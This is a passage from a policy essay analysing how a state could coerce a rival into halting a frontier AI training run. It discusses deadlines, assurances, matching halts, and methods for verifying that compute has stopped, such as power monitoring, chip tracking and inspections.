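B still needs nine weeks to comply. If the gap is tenfold, A can find a workable date at both the slowest and the fastest rate. If it is twofold, A has 20 weeks to choose from at the slowest rate but no workable date at the fastest. B would probably add chips as well, which would shorten all these times. A also has to guess how much computation the dangerous capability requires, which it cannot learn from measurements of efficiency.

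Estimates of how long an intelligence recursion would take differ even more. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute an estimate of days or weeks to Abecassis, while most projections are of months or years. If a recursion took three weeks, A could not wait for it to begin before setting a deadline, because A alone would need four weeks to act. Since A cannot know how long a recursion would take, it would be safer for A to make its demand before one starts.

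A may also be wrong about how far B has come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The essay argues that a state that counts chips and data centres can miss better algorithms, or can see a bid for superintelligence in a stockpile of chips meant only for cloud computing. B might also spread false information to appear further behind, which would lead A to set a later deadline. A could wait for better intelligence, but it would then also have less time to act.

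### What the date tells the rival

If A sets a deadline, B knows how long it has to finish. If B expects to need 14 weeks and A gives it 12, B might make up the difference by moving chips from other work or skipping safety tests. B can also use the date to infer when A thinks the project will succeed. B can guess that A needs about four weeks to act, so a deadline in week 12 suggests that A expects the capability in week 16. If B is actually eight weeks away, it learns that it only has to keep A talking until it finishes.

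Even if B doesn't speed up, stopping becomes less attractive as the deadline approaches, because B has less left to spend to finish. Take the earlier model of B's choice, where finishing is worth 100, A has an 80 percent chance of acting and its sabotage has a 50 percent chance of working. Suppose B still has to spend 12 to finish, at 1 a week. On the day of the demand, A needs to threaten a punishment above 60 to make B halt. Twelve weeks later that spending is done and the punishment must be above 75, so a threat that was large enough when A made it may be too small by the deadline.

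A can avoid much of this by demanding that B stop as soon as it reasonably can, and using the later date only as the deadline for proving that it has stopped. B then makes little extra progress on the project by taking all the time allowed.

### One date, several dates or continuing pressure

A single date is easy to understand and hard for either side to explain away. But A must wait until that date to learn whether B will comply, and if B has not, A must then choose between attacking and backing down.

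With staged dates, A can first demand what B can do quickly. Schelling noted that when Kennedy blockaded Cuba, the Soviet government had about 48 hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision. It could do that by radio and remove the missiles later. A might give B three weeks to end the training run and six more to prove it had done so. If the capability could arrive in 10 weeks, A would still have to decide in week 6, but by then the run should have been off for three weeks and B should have supplied half the proof. That would be much better evidence than a promise, although B might be hiding a second run.

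The drawback is that A has to enforce every date. If B is two days late in opening a building, punishing B looks excessive, but ignoring the delay invites a longer one next time. A could attach a small penalty to each early date and keep its main threat for the last. It would also have to resist adding demands along the way. Schelling warned that the surprises a coercive campaign creates tempt governments to change their aims halfway through.

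A could instead apply pressure that continues until B complies, which leaves no single moment at which A might lose its nerve. Schelling compares this to a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of throwing him out. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and de Gaulle's government said it would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew.

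In an AI project, the latest workable deadline depends on whether the pressure also slows the work. Sanctions on B's banks might leave the training run on schedule, and the latest deadline would then stay the same. If repeated power cuts halved the speed of the run, 10 weeks of work would take 20, and the latest deadline would move from week 6 to week 16. A could then set a workable deadline where none had been possible. This assumes that A can keep the cuts going and that B cannot move the work elsewhere.

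Continuing pressure can also create a deadline that A never chose. The United States named no date when it cut off Japan's oil in July 1941. But Japan depended on that oil, and according to George and Simons, its leaders decided to go to war by early December unless Washington softened its demands. B's leaders might likewise decide they must act before the outages ruin their project.

To stop a large training run, A could combine the methods by starting power cuts immediately, ending them when the run stops, and then setting fixed dates for B to provide proof. If AI agents did the research on scattered clusters that A could not find, B would mostly learn from a deadline how long it had to keep the clusters hidden.

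## Giving the rival an acceptable way to stop

Even with enough time to comply, B's leaders may refuse because giving way might humiliate them or invite further demands. These obstacles often appear together but need different remedies. Humiliation depends on who sees the retreat and what they think caused it, so A can reduce it by keeping its demand private or by giving B's leaders something to show at home. The fear of further demands depends on what A will do next. B can have that fear even if nobody else learns that it gave way, because A will know.

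Sparing B's leaders embarrassment can make A's promise less credible. If the promise is private, A can break it without the world noticing. A would suffer more for breaking a public promise, but a public promise also lets everyone see that B struck a bargain under threat.

### Goliath's curse

Compellent threats often fail, even though states usually aim them at much weaker opponents. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, explained this by adding reputation to a standard model of crisis bargaining. A state that gives in loses what the coercer asked for and also gains a reputation for yielding. If it expects more demands, it may fight a war it will probably lose in order to discourage them. A coercer that understood this could ask for less, or add a side payment to make up for the lost reputation. Sechser argued that strong states tend to underestimate how much they would need to offer.

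Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939 illustrates the problem. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and asking whether Finland would perhaps give up this island. Finland refused, and lost more land in the war that followed than Stalin had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Strength has another disadvantage in Sechser's bargaining model, because a state that expects to win a war with few losses is tempted to demand more, which makes refusal more likely.

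The reputation argument depends on the two sides disagreeing about how likely further confrontations are. If A thought them as likely as B did, it could work out how much B would lose by yielding and offer enough to compensate. Such a disagreement seems plausible for AI, since A's leaders might sincerely regard their demand as a single emergency measure while B's leaders see it as the start of permanent foreign control over their technology.

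Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 threats and found that targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect another challenge. Targets were more likely to resist if the coercer was nearby, had a history of aggression towards them, or could project power over long distances. He acknowledged that his data could not prove that fear of future demands caused the pattern.

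### Why power weakens a promise

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offered a simpler explanation for refusal. Even a target with no interest in looking tough may refuse because it expects the coercer to come back with intolerable demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by giving up what it has now. The coercer's power makes this worse, because a state that would probably win a war can believably threaten one today and just as easily threaten another next year.

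They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had later pressed for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, how likely it was to do so even if the United States agreed, and how firmly the United States should resist.

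On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and the assurance about 0.2 points less believable. A record of keeping its word made China's assurance about a third of a point more believable and had no detectable effect on the threat. That record also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

Greater power still helped China overall because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues pointed out that respondents initially thought the threat about as likely as not to be carried out, so its credibility had plenty of room to rise. If a threat is already almost certain to be carried out, more power may mostly weaken the promise. They also acknowledged that their respondents were ordinary citizens rather than leaders, though they expected leaders to think harder about what a rival would do next.

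If B doubts A's promise not to punish compliance, A must threaten a larger punishment. In the main example of the earlier model of B's choice, A has an 80 percent chance of acting if B refuses, and must threaten a punishment above 68.75 to halt the project. That assumes A would never punish a rival that complied. If B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A would, only the difference between 80 and 20 percent gives B a reason to comply, so the punishment must exceed 91.7. At 40 percent, it must exceed 137.5. At 80 percent, no punishment is large enough, because B expects to be punished just as often whether it complies or refuses.

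Becoming stronger can therefore leave A worse off. Suppose new weapons raise the chance that A acts if B refuses from 80 to 90 percent. They also raise B's estimate of the chance that A will punish it after it complies, from 20 to 40 percent. Sabotage is now more likely, so B's chance of finishing if it refuses falls from 60 to 55 percent. Even so, the punishment A must threaten to make B comply rises from 91.7 to 100.

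### The assurance dilemma

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that even severe and believable threats can fail if the target doubts that compliance will spare it. His book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) traces the problem through four nuclear programmes, using government archives, recordings of leaders' meetings and interviews with officials. Pauly looked at what had changed just before each government made concessions, and found that concessions followed improved assurances more closely than they followed stronger threats. Four selected cases can illustrate how this happens, but they are not enough to estimate how often it does.

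A coercer may punish a rival even after it complies. Some coercers never meant to keep the bargain, but Pauly also describes three ways a sincere coercer can fail to keep it. The first is tying several demands to the same punishment. If A already restricts B's chip imports over a trade dispute and a territorial one, B may expect the restrictions to continue even after it stops its training run. A could reserve a separate penalty for the AI demand, such as a new set of banking sanctions, and lift it once B stops the run.

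A may also lose control of its own side. An ally with capable hackers could keep sabotaging B's data centres, or A's legislature could refuse to lift the sanctions. Pauly proposes that A win over or exclude such spoilers before asking for a concession.

Finally, complying can reveal information that leads the coercer to demand more. If B opens its records to show that a run has stopped, A may discover a second project. Pauly suggests that coercers share what they already know, so the target sees that conceding will reveal little. But if A tells B which data centres it has found, B also learns which ones A has missed.

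Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, illustrates the dilemma. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, hackers infected 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. According to the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, only about 300 victims had paid after a week. Many correctly doubted that payment would restore their files.

A coercer can also destroy the credibility of its assurances by demanding more after each concession. In September 1941 President Roosevelt added two conditions after Japan had moved towards the American position, and in November he added ten demands when Japan's ambassador was ready to comply. Pauly thinks Japan's leaders concluded that the oil embargo would continue whatever they did, although he accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains a war begun by such a militaristic government.

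In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus built a model in which threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. A demand to halt AI work could easily meet that condition, because B may think that complying would leave it helpless against whatever A builds next.

### How the missiles left Cuba

The Soviet Union was still preparing its missiles in Cuba when Kennedy demanded their removal, so he was asking it to halt the work as well as reverse it. In his letter of 27 October 1962 to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Kennedy said that work on the bases had to stop and the missiles had to be made inoperable before the two governments settled the rest. He offered to end the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba in return for the missiles' removal.

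That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. By his own later account, Kennedy said Washington needed a commitment by the next day and called this a statement of fact, not an ultimatum. In his cable to Moscow, Dobrynin described it as a request for an answer the next day. In either version the date was private, so Khrushchev could meet it without appearing to obey an order.

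Robert Kennedy also said that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, provided the Soviets kept this secret. The United States removed them about six months later, and its officials denied the trade for 25 years.

The settlement's private deadline made delay dangerous, because an invasion might follow. The non-invasion pledge offered Cuba more safety if the missiles left. It also made withdrawal less humiliating for Khrushchev, who had said that the missiles were there to defend Cuba and could now tell the public that they had done so. The Jupiter trade gave the Soviets something of military value but did little for their public standing, because they could not mention it. The secrecy mainly protected Kennedy, who did not want to look as if he had bargained away an ally's defences.

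Scholars disagree about which part mattered most. In the traditional American account, Khrushchev simply backed down in the face of a threat. When the Jupiter trade became public, many came to see the settlement as an exchange of missiles. Pauly sides with a minority who give most of the credit to the non-invasion pledge. He relies on the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's letter, which did not mention Turkey. Oleg Troyanovsky, an aide to Khrushchev, recalled that Dobrynin's report arrived while the leaders were already meeting.

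This is good evidence that the Jupiters were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the pledge mattered more than the threat. Khrushchev received both at once, and he might have refused the pledge if he had not feared an invasion. The evidence does count against the claim in Sechser's bargaining chapter that Kennedy's demand left little room for a counteroffer and only a choice between total compliance and war.

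Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was also imperfect. He had made it conditional on international inspection, which Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to allow. The United States never completed a formal agreement, but it didn't invade. The pledge had been good enough for Khrushchev to accept when the alternative was a possible nuclear war.

A could do what the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis: set a deadline privately, make a promise publicly and keep a further concession secret. But the American promise only required the United States to keep refraining from invading Cuba. If A similarly promised not to attack B, it could still train the AI system that B fears.

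### A matching halt

If B stops alone for a year, it will end up six months behind A if it started six months ahead, and 18 months behind if it started six months behind. It may never catch up if A's AI systems speed up A's research in the meantime. B therefore has reason to refuse even if it believes A will never make another demand.

If A also stops, neither side gains on the other. That removes much of the danger for B, and B's leaders can present the halt as an agreement between equals. B's ability to restart within days also gives A a reason to keep its word. But A's halt has to cover the same activities as B's. If both sides end their large training runs while A's research agents continue to improve its algorithms, A will be well ahead when training resumes.

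A freeze also preserves any lead that exists when it begins. If A is ahead, B may see a matching halt as a way to make its inferiority permanent. The two sides could instead agree on a common ceiling, such as a maximum size for any training run. If only A has reached the ceiling, B can advance to it while A waits. The ceiling would have to be below anything that either side considers dangerous, and B's present run might already exceed it.

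A could make a halt easier for B to accept by letting B keep its civilian uses of AI. Hospitals and businesses in B could go on using existing models, and the companies that supply them would still have income while they weren't training new ones. But the chips that serve customers during the day could run research agents at night, so A would have to trust or check more computing if it allowed more civilian use.

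Sharing benefits could help too. A might offer B medical discoveries, or access to A's best models, so that B would not fall behind economically. But B would then have to worry about depending on a supplier that had just threatened it. The Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to rely on American buyers. Pauly recounts that when the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A gift B could keep, such as published research or a copy of a safe model's weights, would be more reassuring than access A could withdraw.

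B should also be wary of concessions that make later resistance harder. When Czechoslovakia surrendered the Sudetenland in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications. Dismantling a data centre would be a similar loss for B, whereas pausing a training run would leave B with the chips and the saved model.

### Promises about power that A does not yet have

A might refuse to stop its own project and offer instead to limit how it would use the results. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable, to reduce the risk that a frightened rival would attack before America completed a very powerful AI. The paper is about a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a state secure its preferred outcomes in every area indefinitely. A restrained state would promise not to use this advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

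A state's present behaviour may reveal little about what it would do with far greater power, and penalties that look severe today may seem trivial to it once it has that power. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or existing ones are tempted by power.

Many ordinary ways of showing good faith work poorly here. A state can usually show that it means something by accepting a loss that an insincere state would refuse. But an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack until its AI was ready, so it would gladly accept the loss and then break its promise. Patell and Guest therefore prefer penalties that a state would suffer only if it broke its word. Public promises work this way, since breaking them damages a state's reputation, but a state that dominated the world might not care much about that.

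Their nearer-term proposals include regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They would also give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. They don't think any one of these would be enough, but hope several together might be. A rival that already doubted America could or would destroy it would need less persuading. Some measures could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

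A stronger assurance would make domination technically impossible, for example through AI systems that always refuse to help with it, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also need to know that no secret model existed, and that a model that seemed harmless would not help design a weapon or a less restrained successor.

Patell and Guest's most interesting speculative proposal for a halt is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest worry that a state with very powerful AI might no longer need those chips, or might take them back by force.

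Escrow looks more promising for securing a matching halt than for securing a promise about how to use superintelligence. While both projects are paused, A has no overwhelming new power, so losing a third of its chips would still hurt it. The host could cut the connection as soon as A began a forbidden run. But A would have to trust the host too, and it could keep other chips hidden at home.

B should generally value a limit on A's project more than a promise about its eventual use. A would have to keep the promise after becoming much more powerful, whereas a halt prevents that gain in power for as long as the halt lasts. If A insists on continuing alone, the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* might make B less likely to attack, but they seem too weak to persuade B to stop its own project.

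### Drexler's coercive cooperation

In *Coercive Cooperation*, the technologist Eric Drexler proposes pressuring a rival towards an arrangement that benefits both sides. He gives each country a payoff of 95 if both seek security through defence. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. On these figures, trying to dominate makes sense only if a country's chance of winning is above 97.5 percent. Drexler thinks countries compete anyway because they don't believe a stable defence is possible, or because their institutions are built for rivalry.

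The result depends heavily on the assumption that domination adds little. Drexler bases this assumption on material wealth, and concedes that this may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. If B's leaders valued victory at 300 instead of 100, they would prefer to gamble whenever their chance of winning was above 49 percent.

Drexler would rely more on warnings than on threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A state making a threat commits itself to an act that would hurt it too and that it might not want to carry out, while a state giving a warning tells its rival what would happen anyway. "If you keep training, we will restart our own run" is mostly a warning, because A would have its own reasons to restart. That makes it easier to believe than a threat to bomb a data centre, and it is also less humiliating to heed.

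Drexler would also redirect the work instead of ending it, so that companies and military laboratories built defensive systems and tools for checking each other's conduct. Engineers would keep their jobs and investors would keep their contracts, which would reduce resistance within B. But these defensive projects need very capable AI, so B would have to continue much of the research that A wants stopped. Nobody has shown that AI-designed defences would be as strong or as easy to verify as he expects. His approach is therefore better suited to what might follow a pause than to obtaining one.

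### Safety as a public reason to stop

If B's own scientists think a training run is dangerous, B's leaders can stop it without mentioning A and say that they are protecting their citizens. American AI leaders made this kind of explanation more plausible in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

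On 26 September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). Such public statements would make a national halt more embarrassing for a leader, whatever reason he gave for it. They would also give foreign governments more reason to doubt an American offer of a matching halt.

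A company's decision to pause might be easier to defend than a national policy. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's pauses that year also didn't require a change in government policy. Even if B's president had ruled out a slowdown, a developer could still announce that one run had failed its safety tests.

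B can cite safety as its reason for stopping only until somebody declares the problem solved. A developer might do that within weeks, and B would then need another reason to stay stopped. B's leaders also lose the safety explanation if A boasts that its threats worked, and their opponents may then accuse every scientist who favours caution of serving a foreign power.

### The US–China dialogue

After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a series of talks with China and a channel for AI incidents. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). As of early October, the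 next exchange was due by November.

These talks could help officials agree on what counts as a large training run or an intelligence recursion before anyone makes a demand. They could also prepare a common ceiling, which would be easier to discuss while neither side was accusing the other. But the two governments had not agreed on a name for the dialogue, and the day after announcing it, Trump ruled out slowing down. As of early October, neither side was known to have agreed to slow down.

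The dialogue would be a poor place to deliver a halt demand. Formal meetings involve many officials, and a leak would make it harder for B to present the halt as its own decision. Waiting for a meeting also takes time, and in the earlier deadline example, a four-week delay left A with no workable date.

The incident channel might carry an urgent message sooner if both governments staffed it with people who could reach their leaders. But using it for threats could make it less useful for accidents, because officials might start to treat every fault report as the start of a negotiation. A would probably do better to send a trusted envoy, as Kennedy did, with authority to offer a matching halt as well as to set a date. The envoy could use terms the dialogue had already defined, so B's leaders would not have to spend time asking what A meant.

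## Showing that the work has stopped

If B accepts A's terms, A owes B something as soon as the work stops, such as an end to the power cuts or a halt of its own. A therefore has to know when B has stopped. If A can't tell, it may keep punishing B after B has complied, or stop the pressure while B continues the work in secret. B also needs a way to prove that it has stopped, because it gains nothing by stopping if A doesn't believe it.

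When one side is trying to deter a rival, it punishes only the violations it sees, so unclear evidence helps the rival. If it is instead trying to compel the rival to halt a project already under way, unclear evidence prolongs the pressure, even if the rival is honest about having stopped.

B has to show both that its known sites are idle and that no other site is active. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks and points out that a cheat will choose wherever inspection is weaker. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of forbidden work in known buildings but only 30 percent in hidden ones, B would cheat in a hidden building, and A's chance of catching it would be about 30 percent.

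### The available evidence

The entries on secrets in this table are partly guesses, because much depends on how B and the inspectors arrange the checks.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Does it exist today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and new construction | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Few | Yes |
| Electricity use | Whether a site is drawing power, and perhaps whether it is training a model | Small sites, and research by AI agents | How busy a site is | Ordinary records do; meters that recognise training have worked only in simulations |
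| Chip inventories | How many chips B should have, and who owns them | Smuggled chips, and the location of many others | B's total computing power | Partly |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips in a building are off | Buildings the inspectors don't know about | The site's layout and security, and possibly its models | Yes, for chips that are switched off |
| Records of computing work | What the chips have been doing | Chips outside the system, and some forged records | Code, data and models, unless automated checks protect them | Mostly not |
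| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and forbidden research | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Anything the staff know | Yes |

### Whether a known site is idle

The simplest way for B to prove that a data centre is idle is to cut its power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a complete shutdown as reliable because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. Inspectors then only have to keep confirming that the chips are off, and they learn little about B's models. However, B loses any AI services that run there.

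If B keeps those services, A has to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes doing this with a meter on the site's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

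Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power data. When the operator did not disguise the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight disguises they tried, only one worked against their best detector, and it hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings. A full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train a model to the same standard by 93 to 267 percent. If large runs behaved the same way, three months of training would take between about six and eleven months on the same chips.

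These results are promising, but nobody has repeated them with measurements from a real data centre. The meter detects training by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it. It would probably miss research by AI agents, which is mostly inference.

To find forbidden research by AI agents, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. In a method described by Baker and colleagues, B declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. Sensors estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of that total, B has to explain the rest. The sensors, the trusted computers and the tests for forged records all need more development.

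AI chips could also log their own work, which would reveal the most. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips. B could tamper with the chips in its own buildings, and if A had supplied the chips, B might suspect A of using the logs to spy.

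*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having AI systems read the code at leading companies, or the requests and answers on monitored chips. If the systems reported only apparent violations, foreign inspectors would not see the rest. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the systems checked everything and that nobody had fooled them. Until they can, a halt that allows inference but forbids research by AI agents will be much harder to verify than one that turns the chips off.

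### Whether another site is active

A can find the largest data centres without B's help. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These sites stand out because they have far more cooling equipment than ordinary buildings of the same size. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

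The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If B is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think A cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be hard to hide. Barnett's figures for training a frontier model cover the same range, so A could be fairly sure that B was not secretly doing one of the largest training runs, but less sure about a smaller one.

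Electricity records can help, but only if the power companies cooperate, and B's companies answer to B's government. Small data centres are also hard to pick out. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

A could instead count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten runs of 100,000 chips. A may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has traced only about 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings.

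New chips are much easier to track because few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could be monitoring those factories within a year and that a secret supply chain would be very difficult to build. If the two sides agreed to stop production altogether, satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm that a factory had closed, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). These measures would keep the number of hidden chips from growing but would not reveal the ones B already had.

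A right to inspect any site at short notice would let A follow up on its suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right and doesn't allow the inspected state to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection. B may have AI chips at military bases, and Barnett expects some states to refuse inspectors there. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation. This would discourage B from refusing just to gain time, but it would also count against an honest government protecting unrelated military secrets.

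Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He cites an American financial regulator that has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010 as a model for rewarding informants. People who expose a secret government project also risk prison, so he suggests offering asylum to them and their families. Interviews are easy to arrange, and electricians or cooling technicians may know as much about a hidden building as its scientists do. But interviewers cannot reliably tell who is lying, even with lie detectors.

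A secret project would currently need some of the few people who can advance frontier AI. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands of them worldwide, and colleagues might notice if the best disappeared. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project may need only chips and a handful of trusted staff, which would leave far fewer people who could reveal it.

Small experiments are the hardest work to find. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one, so B would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. Inspectors could catch such tests by checking the training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. During a complete halt, though, B could save its discoveries until training resumed.

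### How much to trust an inspection

Suppose an inspection detects covert work 90 percent of the time, the rate that nuclear inspectors aim for with significant diversions of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Suppose it also raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and that 10 percent of the states that claim to have complied are cheating.

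If 100 of 1,000 inspections are of cheating states, and inspectors catch 90 of the cheats but wrongly accuse 45 of the 900 honest states, they report 135 violations. Only 90 of these, or about two in three, are real, even though the inspectors rarely make mistakes. A clean report is much more reliable, because only 10 of the 865 states that pass are cheating.

| Case | Chance that a reported violation is real | Chance that a clean report is wrong |
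| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent of states cheat | 67% | 1.2% |
| 2 percent cheat | 27% | 0.2% |
| 50 percent cheat | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10 percent cheat, and inspectors detect only 30 percent of covert work | 40% | 7.6% |

If A attacked after every reported violation, a third of its attacks in the first case would hit a state that had done what A wanted, so A should check again before acting. If a second inspection is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent, two reports of a violation in a row are right about 97 percent of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, since harmless work with a regular rhythm that sets off the power meter once will probably do so again. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. Waiting for two reports also lets more cheats escape, because only 81 percent of them would be caught by both inspections.

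Inspection errors also increase the punishment A has to threaten. In the main example from the earlier model of B's choice, A had an 80 percent chance of acting if B refused, and had to threaten a punishment above 68.75 to make B halt. Suppose instead that B can pretend to comply, and A acts on 80 percent of the violations that inspectors report. If inspectors detect 90 percent of covert work and raise false alarms 5 percent of the time, the punishment must exceed about 87. If they detect only 30 percent, it must exceed 415, because B then has a good chance of finishing in secret. Getting better at finding hidden sites could therefore help A more than acquiring better weapons.

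### Arnold's observability problems

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives four reasons why states will struggle to follow a rival's progress towards superintelligence. He was writing about when to sabotage a project, and his objections apply differently when a state is checking whether a rival has halted one.

One is his earlier point that a state counting a rival's chips and data centres can miss improvements in its algorithms. This is a serious problem for a state deciding whether a rival has come too close. It matters less once A has demanded that B switch off a particular run, because A can check that the run is off without knowing how close B was. It matters again if the demand also covers research, which can continue on a few chips.

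Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to keep up with. A verified halt largely solves this problem at known sites, because a training run that is switched off cannot make a sudden advance. A burst at a hidden site might be over before A found the site.

Arnold's third concern is that development will be spread over many companies and places. He counts at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone. A halt doesn't reduce the number of places A has to watch, and may increase it if B moves work out of its best-known buildings. Arnold also thinks Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. If he is right, China could check an American halt more easily than the United States could check a Chinese one, and Chinese leaders would have to allow more inspection to get relief from American pressure.

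Spying on a rival's project can cause a crisis. A state that breaks into the rival's laboratory to check on its progress can also steal its methods, and the rival may not know whether the state meant to check or to steal. Inspections that the rival has agreed to should cause less alarm, but they could still expose the same secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is a fair defence of the proposal, but it doesn't help A find out whether B has stopped.

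### Whether civilian and military AI are too entangled

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because monitoring risks exposing secrets. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that how hard this is depends on whether outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widespread, they will see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

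In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for ordinary arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and deeply integrated. They propose that leading states and companies instead form an "AI cartel" and agree on standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Inspectors could use such standards to decide which systems B may keep running during a halt, but not to confirm that a training run had ended.

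Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the same two tests in *The Manhattan Trap* and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. They also think no economy would depend on the project before it was finished. States could protect some secrets by keeping the project's training clusters separate from the chips their armed forces use. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

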